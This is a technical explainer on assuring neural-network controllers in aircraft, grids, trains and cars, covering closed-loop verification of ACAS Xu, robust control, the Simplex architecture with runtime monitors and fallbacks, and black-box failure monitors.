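The aircraft networks from the verification competition show what a proof about the network alone can miss. They belong to ACAS Xu, a system that keeps an unmanned aircraft clear of another aircraft, called the intruder. Its original rule was a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for older aircraft computers. The networks that replaced it take up about 3 megabytes, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020).

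Much of the early work proved properties of single outputs, for example that the network must advise a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports proofs that rule out some or all of the wrong advisories in 177 regions of a network's inputs. These proofs don't establish that the aircraft miss each other, because a turn may come too late or a later advisory may reverse it.

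Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that no collision could happen. They assumed ideal conditions, with perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They divided all possible near-collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude, into 1,267,200 groups. From each group they worked backwards one second at a time, looking for a path that began with the aircraft out of range of each other.

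The search usually found a collision within a minute. Replaying these paths with the original networks also produced collisions. In one, the aircraft was slow and its turn came too late, which a longer detection range might fix. In a worse failure, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network commanded a turn that brought it back.

Simulation would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters in which the aircraft were converging in altitude, and about seven ended in a near-collision. The fastest aircraft in those encounters was flying at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

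A check of 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes, proved a modified version of ACAS Xu safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The modified system rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid of values before they reach the networks. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a program can run the networks on every one. The method therefore doesn't need the networks' weights, although a network normally can't be verified from its inputs and outputs alone. It is practical only for networks with few input variables, like those in ACAS Xu, and the proof applies only if the operator installs the rounding.

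Other closed-loop proofs have succeeded on simpler versions. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified two open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. The collisions that Bak and Tran found also involve an early prototype, so they are weak evidence of how safe a finished product would be. But they show that a regulator should ask for proof that the aircraft stay apart, even when the networks have passed every check.

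### When the model is wrong

All of these proofs rely on equations for the physical system, and the real system may behave differently. Suppose the true growth factor in the example is 1.5 instead of 1.2. A network that meets the old error limit of 0.4 could then take the state from 1 to 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.3.

Robust control, a branch of engineering that is several decades old, deals with this by proving safety for a whole range of models. If the true growth factor may differ from 1.2 by up to δ, the state stays safe as long as

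$$|e(x)| \le 0.4 - \delta.$$

With δ = 0.3, the network may differ from the simple rule by only 0.1, which also limits how much it can improve on the rule. At δ = 0.4 it must follow the rule exactly, and above that the engineer needs a different rule or a better model.

The same idea works for larger systems. Donti and colleagues use w for both outside disturbances and errors in the model, and let its allowed size grow with the state and the action. Wei and colleagues require

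$$\nabla V(x)^{\top} f(x,\pi(x)) + \bigl\|\nabla V(x)^{\top} G\bigr\|\,\epsilon(x) < 0$$

everywhere except close to the target. The first term is the rate at which V changes according to the model. The second is the most that an error of size ε(x), acting through the matrix G, could add to it.

The guarantee's effect on performance ranged from almost nothing on the microgrid to a more than fourfold rise in average loss for one of the drone networks. Part of this effect probably comes from the simple form of V, which rules out some safe actions. A better V might recover some of the lost performance without weakening the guarantee.

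The bound on model error is harder to establish. An engineer can measure the difference between predicted and actual behaviour many times and still miss the largest difference, just as sampling can miss a network's worst output. The problem is less severe for model error, because physics often limits how wrong a model of a generator or a power line can be.

A proof about a model covers the real system only if someone also bounds the difference between the two. This problem is most obvious when the model is itself learned. For example, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a drone whose equations of motion have been replaced by a small neural network. Zhou and colleagues bound the difference by limiting how fast both the real and the learned dynamics can change between measured points, according to *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for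 Adaptive Control* (2026). *From Data to Global Asymptotic Stability of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) instead works without a model. It builds a controller and a Lyapunov function for each part of a network from one recorded run of that part, then combines them into a proof for the whole network, assuming that the unknown equations are polynomials.

Model error is a more serious objection for roads than for grids, because engineers can model a power line well but can't predict a pedestrian's next step. At 30 miles per hour, a car braking hard needs about 13 metres to stop, even with no reaction time. To be safe against every step a pedestrian could physically take, it would have to slow down for almost everyone standing near the kerb. A practical proof for driving therefore has to assume narrower limits on how people behave, and it no longer applies when someone goes outside those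 limits.

A bound on model error can also stop being true after deployment, for example when equipment ages or an operator connects a new kind of inverter. Comparing each predicted state with the measured one could reveal this, but only once the real system has started to deviate from the model.

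## Backing an unproven controller with a monitor and a fallback

Proofs about a learned controller are impractical when the network is too large to verify or changes too often. An engineer can instead leave the network unproven, add a simpler controller that is proven safe, and use a monitor to switch control between the two.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), he explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proven correct. The fast program runs first. A small verified checker lets it rearrange the items but not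 add, delete or change any, then tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the list always ends up sorted whatever the fast program does.

A controller is harder to check because often nobody can say whether a particular steering command is correct. Sha points out that the monitor only has to determine whether the command would leave the system in a state the simple controller can still handle.

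His practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. A second controller uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which by then had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range where the older laws can stabilize it.

The engineer still has to prove that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the simple controller, that both run on time, and that the simple controller works despite the faults. These proofs don't depend on the network's weights, so they remain valid after retraining.

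### When the monitor has to switch

A system can be within its limits but in a state from which no fallback can guarantee to keep it there. In the system from the previous section, the next state is 1.2x + u + w, the disturbance w is at most 0.1 in size, and |x| must not exceed 1. If the actuator can only deliver actions u between −0.2 and 0.2, a fallback can keep the system safe forever from any state up to 0.5 in size. At x = 0.6, the system is still well inside the limit, but even if the fallback pushes back as hard as it can, disturbances could take the state to 0.62, then 0.644, and eventually past 1.

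Let S be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. The monitor may leave the network in charge at state x only if

$$\mathrm{Reach}(x,\Delta) \subseteq S,$$

where Reach(x, Δ) contains every state the system could enter before the fallback next has a chance to take over. The interval Δ includes the time until the next check and any delay in switching.

If the monitor can't check the network's command in advance, it has to allow for the worst one. From x = 0.167, a push of 0.2 in the wrong direction and a disturbance of 0.1 take the state to 0.5, so the network may act only while |x| is at most 0.167. If the monitor checks the state only every second step, the network must not act at all, because two such steps could take the state from 0 to 0.66. A monitor that checks each command before it takes effect can let the network act in more states. At x = 0.4, for example,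 it can accept any available command of −0.08 or lower.

For a train, the margin is a distance. At speed v, with braking rate a and a total delay τ before the brakes act, the train needs

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A train travelling at 160 km/h (44.4 metres per second) and braking at 0.9 m/s² needs about 1,100 metres to stop, plus 44 metres for each second of delay before the brakes act. With a three-second delay, it needs about 1,230 metres. If the monitor raises the alarm only when the train is 500 metres from a red signal, the train will pass the signal at about 118 km/h, even with no delay. The monitor therefore has to compare the braking distance with the distance to the signal throughout the journey and act while the train still appears to be running normally, because an alarm at the moment of failure is too late.

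### Switching, filtering and shielding

Simplex switches to another controller, whereas a safety filter keeps the learned controller in use and changes an unsafe command as little as possible. The guard that Donti and colleagues built into their networks is a filter. If the network proposes 0.1 at x = 0.4, a filter would change this to −0.08, and the next state could be as high as 0.5, the edge of the recoverable set. A Simplex fallback might instead apply −0.2, which would keep the next state at 0.38 or less. The filter stays closer to the network's command, but it can leave the system at the edge, where the next command may need correcting too.

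Many filters solve an optimisation problem at every step. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that a filter can be unsafe if the problem has no solution or the solver performs badly. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues write in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) that filters also introduce chattering, meaning rapid changes back and forth. They add that Simplex has a different weakness, since it can give the complex controller only as much freedom as the proof for the fallback allows. If an engineer could prove the fallback safe only up to 0.3 in the example, the network would be kept out of the states between 0.3 and 0.5 for no physical reason.

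In reinforcement learning, a shield blocks forbidden actions. A program usually computes it in advance from a simplified finite-state model and a formal statement of what must never happen. In each state, the shield either offers the agent only the safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice. Shields suit controllers that choose from a list of actions. For a traffic-signal agent, the shield would remove every action that gives conflicting directions a green light at the same time. A shield can also work during training, so that the agent causes no accidents while it learns. However, the agent may then never learn to avoid those accidents itself, which would make it dangerous without the shield.

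### When the fallback is unproven too

Engineers have no general method for constructing a proven fallback for a nonlinear system. Mehmood and colleagues therefore designed Black-Box Simplex, which requires no proof for either the main controller or the backup controller. At each step, the main controller proposes a command, and the backup controller plans a sequence that starts with that command and ends in a safe state. The monitor simulates the whole sequence, or computes reachable sets if the system is uncertain. If the sequence keeps the system safe indefinitely, the monitor stores it and carries out its first command. Otherwise, the monitor follows the sequence it stored earlier.

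The safety proof relies on the system starting with a safe plan in storage, which the monitor replaces only with another safe plan. A safe plan is therefore always available, even if the planner crashes or the check runs out of time. Mehmood and colleagues also proved that the main controller keeps full control if it proposes only recoverable commands and both the planner and the monitor recognise every safe plan.

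They tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft that started at points around a circle and flew straight towards the opposite side. The backup planner used early ACAS Xu networks, from the family that Bak and Tran later found could allow collisions. The table compares these networks used directly with the same networks inside Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

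| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks acting directly | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks acting directly forced much larger detours. With 15, the aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. They cleared the 1,500-foot limit by only half a foot, and the check assumed that they would fly exactly as simulated. But the usual threshold for a near-collision is 500 feet, so a modest model error would not have caused one.

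In a second test, 12 simulated robots crossed a circle. The monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times, and all the robots reached their targets without colliding. For seven robots with uncertain motion, computing the reachable set took about two milliseconds on a laptop.

The aircraft model is slower, at about 55 times real time per aircraft. A laptop that simulated 15 aircraft one after another would cover only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. A late check does not make the system unsafe, because the aircraft follow the stored plan, but that plan would replace the main controller more often.

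Recent work extends Simplex in other directions. Jäger and colleagues went back to proven fallbacks but gave a mobile robot several to choose from according to the conditions. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when its main controller was trained by imitation. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies Simplex to perception and lets the learned and safety components cooperate. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether, after a command, the car could still complete its journey, reaching its remaining checkpoints and staying out of prohibited areas.

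### How much reliability a simple monitor adds

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how much reliability an engineer can claim for a complex system with a simple backup. They started from the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, where either of two protection systems can shut the reactor down. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The other is hard-wired and much simpler.

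As with separately written programs, an engineer can't just multiply the two systems' failure rates, because the same demands may be hard for both. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each system fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail together on one demand in a million, but in this example both fail on one in 10,000.

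Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about the simple system. They call it perfect if it would never fail, on any demand. Let p be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand, and q the probability that the simple system is imperfect. Both systems can fail together only if the simple one is imperfect, so

$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{both fail}) &\le P(\text{complex fails and simple is imperfect})\\
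&= P(\text{complex fails}) \times P(\text{simple is imperfect}) = pq.
\end{aligned}$$

The multiplication is valid because whether the simple system is imperfect does not vary from one demand to the next. If p and q are known, learning that the simple system has a flaw does not change the probability that the complex one will fail on a particular demand. The bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect backup fails every time the complex system does.

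In practice, an assessor doesn't know p and q, and evidence about one may affect beliefs about the other. For example, a failure of the complex system in testing may suggest that its developers misunderstood a requirement that both systems share. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for such common causes, which gives approximately

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le C + pq.$$

With their example values of 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for p and 10⁻² for q, the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵. By the clean-test formula, showing this rate through testing alone would take about 150,000 tests without a failure, compared with 3,000 to support the value of p. Half of the bound comes from common causes, so cutting the backup's probability of imperfection tenfold, to 10⁻³, would lower the total only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Some doubt that a single constant handles the dependence adequately, and Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to the problem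 in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

The argument also works for a controller that runs continuously with a monitor. If the controller breaks a safety property once in 10,000 hours and the monitor has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect, undetected violations occur at most once in 10 million hours, not counting those caused by parts the two share, such as sensors.

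This favours a monitor simple enough to prove correct, because nobody can defend a small q otherwise. A neural-network monitor known to miss some failures is certainly imperfect, so its q is 1 and the bound is p, the same as with no monitor. Such a monitor may still catch most failures, but the engineer has to measure how often it misses the ones the controller actually produces. The same applies to Waymo's validation layer if its AI-based parts sometimes miss a bad path.

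A perfect monitor can still check the wrong thing. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in 2005 because their fuel tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer could not send its commands. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

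### What the aviation standard asks for

The standards organisation ASTM International has turned the Simplex idea into a standard for uncrewed aircraft, F3269. Its 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior*, applies to functions that designers can't assure by the usual aviation methods, including machine learning. The design has an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one fallback, called a recovery function. The designer must provide enough evidence for each of these parts, but not for the function they guard.

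In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who belonged to the group that revised the standard, explain its requirements. The monitor and the fallback need the same level of assurance that the learned function would have needed alone. The fallback may perform less well, but it has to be safe in all conditions where the learned function operates. If a drone's monitor works in winds up to 15 metres per second but its fallback can land safely only in winds up to 10, the drone may fly only in winds up to 10.

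The monitor must also switch early enough. The designer first sets the bounds that the aircraft must not cross, then derives an earlier trigger threshold from them. The 2017 edition specified the timing as the delays in sensing, deciding and starting the recovery, plus the time the manoeuvre takes. As in the train example, a slower system needs an earlier threshold.

F3269 allows the monitor to watch either the learned function or only the aircraft's behaviour, so the function can be treated as a black box. In an example from the German Aerospace Center, a cargo drone flies over unpopulated areas. If it crosses a virtual boundary, the monitor ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. One stated aim of the revision is to let manufacturers upgrade the learned function after certification with few changes to the approval.

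### Where the design breaks

Simplex needs a state in which the system can safely remain. A car can pull over and a drone can land, although stopping a car is unsafe in some freeway lanes. The simulated F-16s had a stored plan to circle forever, but real aircraft would run out of fuel. Mehmood and colleagues describe circling as a way to gain time for a human to intervene. A power grid has no such state, so its fallback must keep the grid running until someone repairs or replaces the learned controller.

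A fallback that is safe for one unit may be dangerous when many units use it at once. In the San Francisco blackout, many robotaxis waited at the same time, blocking streets and delaying emergency services. Suppose 500 grid batteries, each supplying 2 MW, disconnect whenever their monitors detect an abnormal frequency. Losing one hardly matters, but if the frequency drops and all 500 disconnect, the grid loses 1,000 MW. The frequency then falls further, which may trigger monitors elsewhere.

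Identical units are especially likely to switch together. Software faults shared by every copy are the main common-cause concern in digital control of nuclear plants, according to work cited in *GURU* (2026), and the established defence is to use different designs. But different designs do not help if the same outside event triggers all the monitors, so the engineer has to prove that the fallback is safe when every unit uses it at once. Cui's frequency response has such a proof, which under its assumptions covers a grid where every inverter follows a rising response. A battery that falls back to that response would keep supporting the grid instead of disconnecting.

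Needless switching can cause harm too. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as faulty data, but the aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast. The alarm triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby note that the monitor worked as specified, but that the specification was a poor guide to whether the equipment had failed. When a false alarm is this dangerous, designers need strong evidence that the monitor will rarely raise one, as well as evidence that it will rarely miss a real failure.

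Frequent switching can wear out equipment or cancel the benefit of the learned controller, even if each switch is harmless. Using two thresholds reduces chattering. In the running example, the fallback could take over when the next state might exceed 0.5 and return control only once the state is below 0.3. The 2017 edition of F3269 advised manufacturers to minimise nuisance triggers and to treat repeated use of the fallback on one flight as a possible sign of a fault in the main function.

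A rule about braking distance is easy to verify, but in a camera-based system the distance to the obstacle may come from the same network whose errors the monitor is supposed to catch. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks for producing an independent answer. A radar or laser sensor can supply one for some obstacles. Otherwise, the monitor has to look for signs that the network may be wrong, and proving that the monitor follows its rule correctly does not show that it will catch every error.

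## How black-box monitors work

A black-box monitor looks for signs of failure without reading the controller's weights or activations, but researchers differ on what else it may use. The strictest version is in *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (2026), where the monitor receives only the short sequence of future states or actions that a learned model outputs, along with scores computed from it. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, also allow the controller's inputs and possibly its training data. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, note that "data-box" would be a more accurate name for monitors built from the training data. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, don't use the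 training data but add measurements of the physical system and its surroundings.

Here, "black-box monitor" has its wider sense of any monitor that works without access to the controller's internals. This excludes Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network several times with random neurons switched off and compares the outputs. Schotschneider and colleagues list it among methods that monitor outputs, but switching off neurons requires access to the network's internals.

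### Checks against physical limits

The simplest monitor calculates how far a command is from a limit and raises an alarm if the command breaks that limit. In the two-generator town, generator A's setting must lie between 0 and 100 MW. Suppose A can also change its output by at most 3 MW a minute. A command to go from 60 to 90 MW within five minutes then fails the check, because A can only reach 75 MW in that time.

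A command can be within a generator's own limits and still overload another part of the grid. If generator B supplies the town through a line that carries at most 40 MW, setting B to 50 MW would overload the line even though B can safely produce that much. To catch this, the monitor has to calculate the power flows that the proposed settings would cause and check each one against the limit of the line carrying it. It therefore needs a model of the grid, but not of the neural network.

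*Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* separates three signs of an odd command: a breach of a known limit, an unusually large jump, and a disagreement with a learned model of the system. It does so because each supports a different conclusion. A command beyond a generator's maximum is certainly wrong. A sudden jump in braking force may be a correct response to a child in the road, and if two learned models disagree, either could be wrong.

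### Rules about a whole trajectory

Some safety properties concern a sequence of states. For example, a grid operator may tolerate a short voltage dip but not a long one. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. Suppose that whenever the voltage v falls below 0.90 pu, it must reach at least 0.95 pu within two seconds:

$$\varphi = \mathbf{G}\bigl(v < 0.90 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\; v \ge 0.95\bigr).$$

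G means "at all times" and F with the subscript [0,2] means "at some time in the next two seconds". A monitor reads the measured voltage and computes a robustness score. As *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) explains, a positive score means that the trajectory satisfies the rule, a negative score means that it breaks the rule, and the size gives the degree. For this rule the score is

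$$\rho = \min_{t}\; \max\Bigl(v(t) - 0.90,\;\; \max_{t \le t' \le t+2} v(t') - 0.95\Bigr).$$

The outer maximum is there because a moment causes no problem if the voltage isn't low or if it recovers in time. The minimum selects the worst moment. Suppose the voltage, measured once a second, is 1.00, 0.88, 0.91, 0.97, 0.99 and 1.00 pu. The table covers the four moments for which the next two seconds are known.

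| Time (s) | Voltage | Voltage minus 0.90 | Best in next 2 s, minus 0.95 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.88 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The score is 0.02, so the voltage satisfied the rule with 0.02 pu to spare. If it had recovered only to 0.94 pu by second 3, the score would have been −0.01.

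In operation, the monitor has to score a trajectory before it is complete. At second 2 it has recorded the dip but not the recovery, so the score for the dip is at least −0.02 and could still end up positive. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) defines scores for such incomplete trajectories, and tools such as *RTAMT* (2025) compute robustness scores at runtime. An alarm raised only when a violation is certain comes too late to prevent it. Raising the alarm at a small positive score gives some warning but causes more false alarms.

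Trajectories can also reveal that a proof no longer applies. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a barrier function, the boundary used in closed-loop proofs, changes from step to step as it should. The monitor accumulates evidence against the barrier and raises an alarm when there is enough. If the barrier is valid, the chance of a false alarm during an episode stays below a chosen level no matter when the episode stops, but this guarantee does not limit missed failures.

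### Unfamiliar camera images

Nobody can write down limits for a camera image, so some monitors measure how unusual it is. SelfOracle, from *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into far fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Its developers train it on the same images as the driving network. It learns to rebuild familiar scenes well, but usually does worse on unfamiliar ones. With x for the n pixel values of the image and x̂ for the rebuilt ones, the score is the reconstruction error

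$$u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat x_i)^2.$$

Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness values 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. If the autoencoder returns 0.25, 0.75, 0.8 and 0.2, the mean squared error is 0.00125. In fog the pixels might be 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. An autoencoder that has only learned clear scenes might return 0.3, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, with an error of 0.05, 40 times higher. SelfOracle combines the errors of recent images, so that one odd image doesn't trigger the alarm, and raises the alarm when the combined error passes a threshold set from normal driving.

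In the 2019 tests, signs of trouble appeared in images up to about six seconds before the car misbehaved. The paper advises caution about this result because the disturbances on the test tracks were designed to grow smoothly. A sudden disturbance would give less warning. *DeepGuard* (2021) also uses reconstruction error, and Sharifi and colleagues say it is meant to prevent collisions with other vehicles at the roadside.

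According to Grewal and colleagues, the main criticism of SelfOracle is that it shares only a training set with the driving network. If an engineer installs a faulty driving network, SelfOracle's score for any given image does not change. Ayerdi and colleagues tested autoencoders on a small robot with deliberately faulty driving networks. One type detected about a tenth of the failures, and three other types detected none.

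In a driving simulator, however, the best type of monitor caught 79% of the failures that faulty networks caused, possibly because a faulty network steers the car into unusual positions, from which the road looks unfamiliar. If so, the monitor was reacting to bad driving that had already begun. This monitor also raised false alarms in an average of 17% of the normal driving tests, even though those images came from the training track.

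### Changing the input on purpose

Consistency monitors use the controller's output as well. MarMot, the monitor that Ayerdi and colleagues designed, alters each camera image in a way that should have a predictable effect, runs the driving network on the altered image and compares the two answers. Darkening, raising the contrast, adding noise and blurring should leave the steering angle almost unchanged. Mirroring the image should reverse it. For mirroring, the score is

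$$u = \bigl|-s(x) - s(\mathrm{mirror}(x))\bigr|,$$

where s is the steering angle. If the network steers 0.20 to the right, which counts as +0.20, the mirrored image should produce −0.20. If it produces −0.05, the score is 0.15. MarMot combines the scores of the last ten images. Ayerdi and colleagues set the threshold for the rover 10% above the highest score in seven laps of normal driving.

MarMot was tested on a small rover that followed coloured tape indoors at up to 0.4 metres per second, and on recordings from a simulated car. The rover tests included camera images disturbed with filters such as fog and blur, surroundings changed by covering lines or adding obstacles, and driving networks with faults such as wrong training labels. The table shows the share of failures that MarMot detected.

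| Test | Change to the image | Image filters or simulated weather | Changed surroundings | Faulty driving network | False alarms in normal driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover, circuit 1 | Mirroring | 35% | 44% | 100% | 0% |
| Rover, circuit 2 | Mirroring | 65% | 56% | 100% | 10% |
| Simulated car | Mirroring | 54% | not tested | 43% | 20% |
| Simulated car | Higher contrast | 17% | not tested | 88% | 20% |

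The results for faulty networks are impressive, but the change that worked best on the rover was not the best in the simulator. An engineer has to choose one before knowing which failures will occur. Using several at once might catch more failures, but would probably also cause more false alarms. The figures for changed surroundings come from only nine recordings per circuit, so each recording shifts the rate by 11 percentage points.

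Part of the difference between the columns arises because the monitor had more time to raise the alarm when the network was faulty. Rovers with faulty networks stayed on the track for an average of 20 to 40 seconds, while those with disturbed images left it within about five to seven seconds. When Ayerdi and colleagues required the alarm to come one or two seconds before the rover left the track, detection of image disturbances became much worse. Detection of faulty networks hardly changed, even with four seconds' notice.

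MarMot also raised alarms for faults that did no harm. On laps that the rover completed despite a mildly faulty network, mirroring raised an alarm 53% of the time on circuit 1 and 23% on circuit 2. A higher threshold would have perfectly separated these laps from the ones that ended off the track. But the networks that drove the rover off the track also had more severe faults, so this doesn't show that MarMot can distinguish a harmless fault from a dangerous one of similar severity.

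Unlike purely passive monitors, MarMot must be able to send extra images to the controller. If the driving network remembers earlier images, each test also requires saving and restoring that memory. The changes to the images have to suit the task. Mirroring works for staying in a lane but not for overtaking, which drivers can usually do only on one side.

The same idea could work for the two-generator town. When demand is above 100 MW, adding 1 MW should leave generator A's setting unchanged. The faulty network, which lets A take a tenth of the excess, would raise A by 0.1 MW and fail the test. The network would pass a test of whether the two settings add up to the demand, because its settings always do.

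Another monitor compares real inputs with each other instead of altering them. In *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) present Clemont, a tool that stores every input and output of a system and raises the alarm if two similar inputs have led to dissimilar outputs:

$$d_X(x,x') \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad d_Z\bigl(f(x),f(x')\bigr) > \delta.$$

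Here d_X and d_Z measure the distance between inputs and between outputs, while ε and δ are limits the user chooses. With ε at 1 MW and δ at 5 MW, Clemont would raise the alarm if the town's network set A to 100 MW at a demand of 120 MW and to 92 MW at a demand of 120.5 MW. Clemont also returns the earlier cases that conflict with the new one for an expert to examine.

Gupta and colleagues designed Clemont for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, but write that it could easily extend to numerical outputs. It handled models with more than 350 million parameters and 150,000 input values, and took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision. That is fast enough for a controller that sets a generator's output every five minutes, but too slow for a car that processes ten images a second.

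Choosing δ is hard for a controller because a correct controller sometimes has to change its output sharply after a small change in the input, for example when a light turns red. The monitor also never raises an alarm for a network that always makes the same mistake.

### Forecasting a safety measure

A controller's mistake matters only if it leads to danger. Sharifi and colleagues give the example of a car that takes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance. Their monitor therefore forecasts a physical safety measure. This could be the gap to the vehicle ahead, but in their tests it was how far a vehicle strayed from the centreline or how far its heading deviated from it. With a limit of 5 metres, the distance measure is

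$$y_t = |\text{distance from centreline}| - 5,$$

so a value of zero or more is a violation. The monitor reads recent values of y, recent outputs of the learned component and conditions such as the weather. It then forecasts a range of possible values for each of the next three seconds, about the minimum time a person needs to take over. If an aircraft is 3 metres from the line and drifting outwards, y is −2. The median forecast might peak at −0.5 and the 99.5th percentile at 0.3. A monitor that uses the median would stay silent, while one that uses the 99.5th percentile would raise the alarm.

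Sharifi and colleagues tested four forecasting networks on 1,996 simulated runs of an aircraft taxiing on a runway and on 175 short stretches of simulated driving. The table shows results for the Temporal Fusion Transformer, the most accurate of the four at predicting violations.

| Safety measure | Forecast used | Violations predicted | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, distance | Median | 98.5% | 99.3% |
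| Aircraft, distance | 99.5th percentile | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Aircraft, heading | Median | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| Aircraft, heading | 99.5th percentile | 93.2% | 30.8% |
| Car, distance | Median | 62.7% | 88.0% |
| Car, distance | 99.5th percentile | 98.5% | 60.5% |

The 100.0% is rounded, and the monitor still missed about 17 violations on average. The figure probably also overstates how well the monitor can predict a new danger. In many runs the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real one and stayed on it, which made it easy to predict that the aircraft would still be out of bounds three seconds later. For heading, where violations were rarer, more than two thirds of the alarms were false at the most cautious setting.

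The forecasters were also trained on the early part of each run and tested on the later part of the same run. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the forecasters would perform in conditions missing from the training runs. The monitor relied on exact values of y from the simulator, but a real aircraft would have to measure its distance from the line, for example by satellite positioning, with some error.

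Three of the four networks, including the most accurate, needed about two milliseconds per forecast, well within the time between two control commands. Looking 12 seconds ahead instead of three generally made the forecasts less accurate.

### What monitoring from outside makes possible

Black-box monitors have the practical advantage of working across suppliers. Sharifi and colleagues point out that companies often build autonomous systems from parts made by others and don't receive the weights or training data. A grid operator in this position could still check generator settings and line currents.

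Some black-box monitors also still work after the controller is retrained. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a software release, but that release would not have changed a rule that a car must not move past a school bus until the bus's stop arm has retracted. A monitor checking that rule would probably have caught the fault, as long as the car could still detect the arm.

This advantage is weaker for learned monitors. A forecaster trained on one controller's behaviour may be wrong about the next version, and SelfOracle must be retrained when the driving network's training images change. MarMot's changes to the image remain valid, but its threshold may need to be reset.

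A black-box monitor can also be independent of the controller, with its own sensors and software. If the town's faulty meter shows 100 MW when demand is 140 MW, a monitor that reads the same meter will accept a total setting of 100 MW. A monitor that measures the grid's frequency instead would detect the shortfall, because the frequency falls when generators supply too little power.

### Failures that give no outside warning

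Some failures become visible only when the controller issues the bad command. In one of Bak and Tran's ACAS Xu collisions, the network turned the aircraft back towards the intruder. Nothing in the earlier flight path indicated that this would happen, and the turn was within the aircraft's limits. A monitor would have had to calculate where the turn led while the aircraft could still avoid the intruder.

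If a network that sets generator output calculates each setting without using the previous ones, its earlier settings give even less warning of a bad one. It may produce a hundred good settings and then a terrible one. Only a check on each command before it takes effect can stop the first bad setting.

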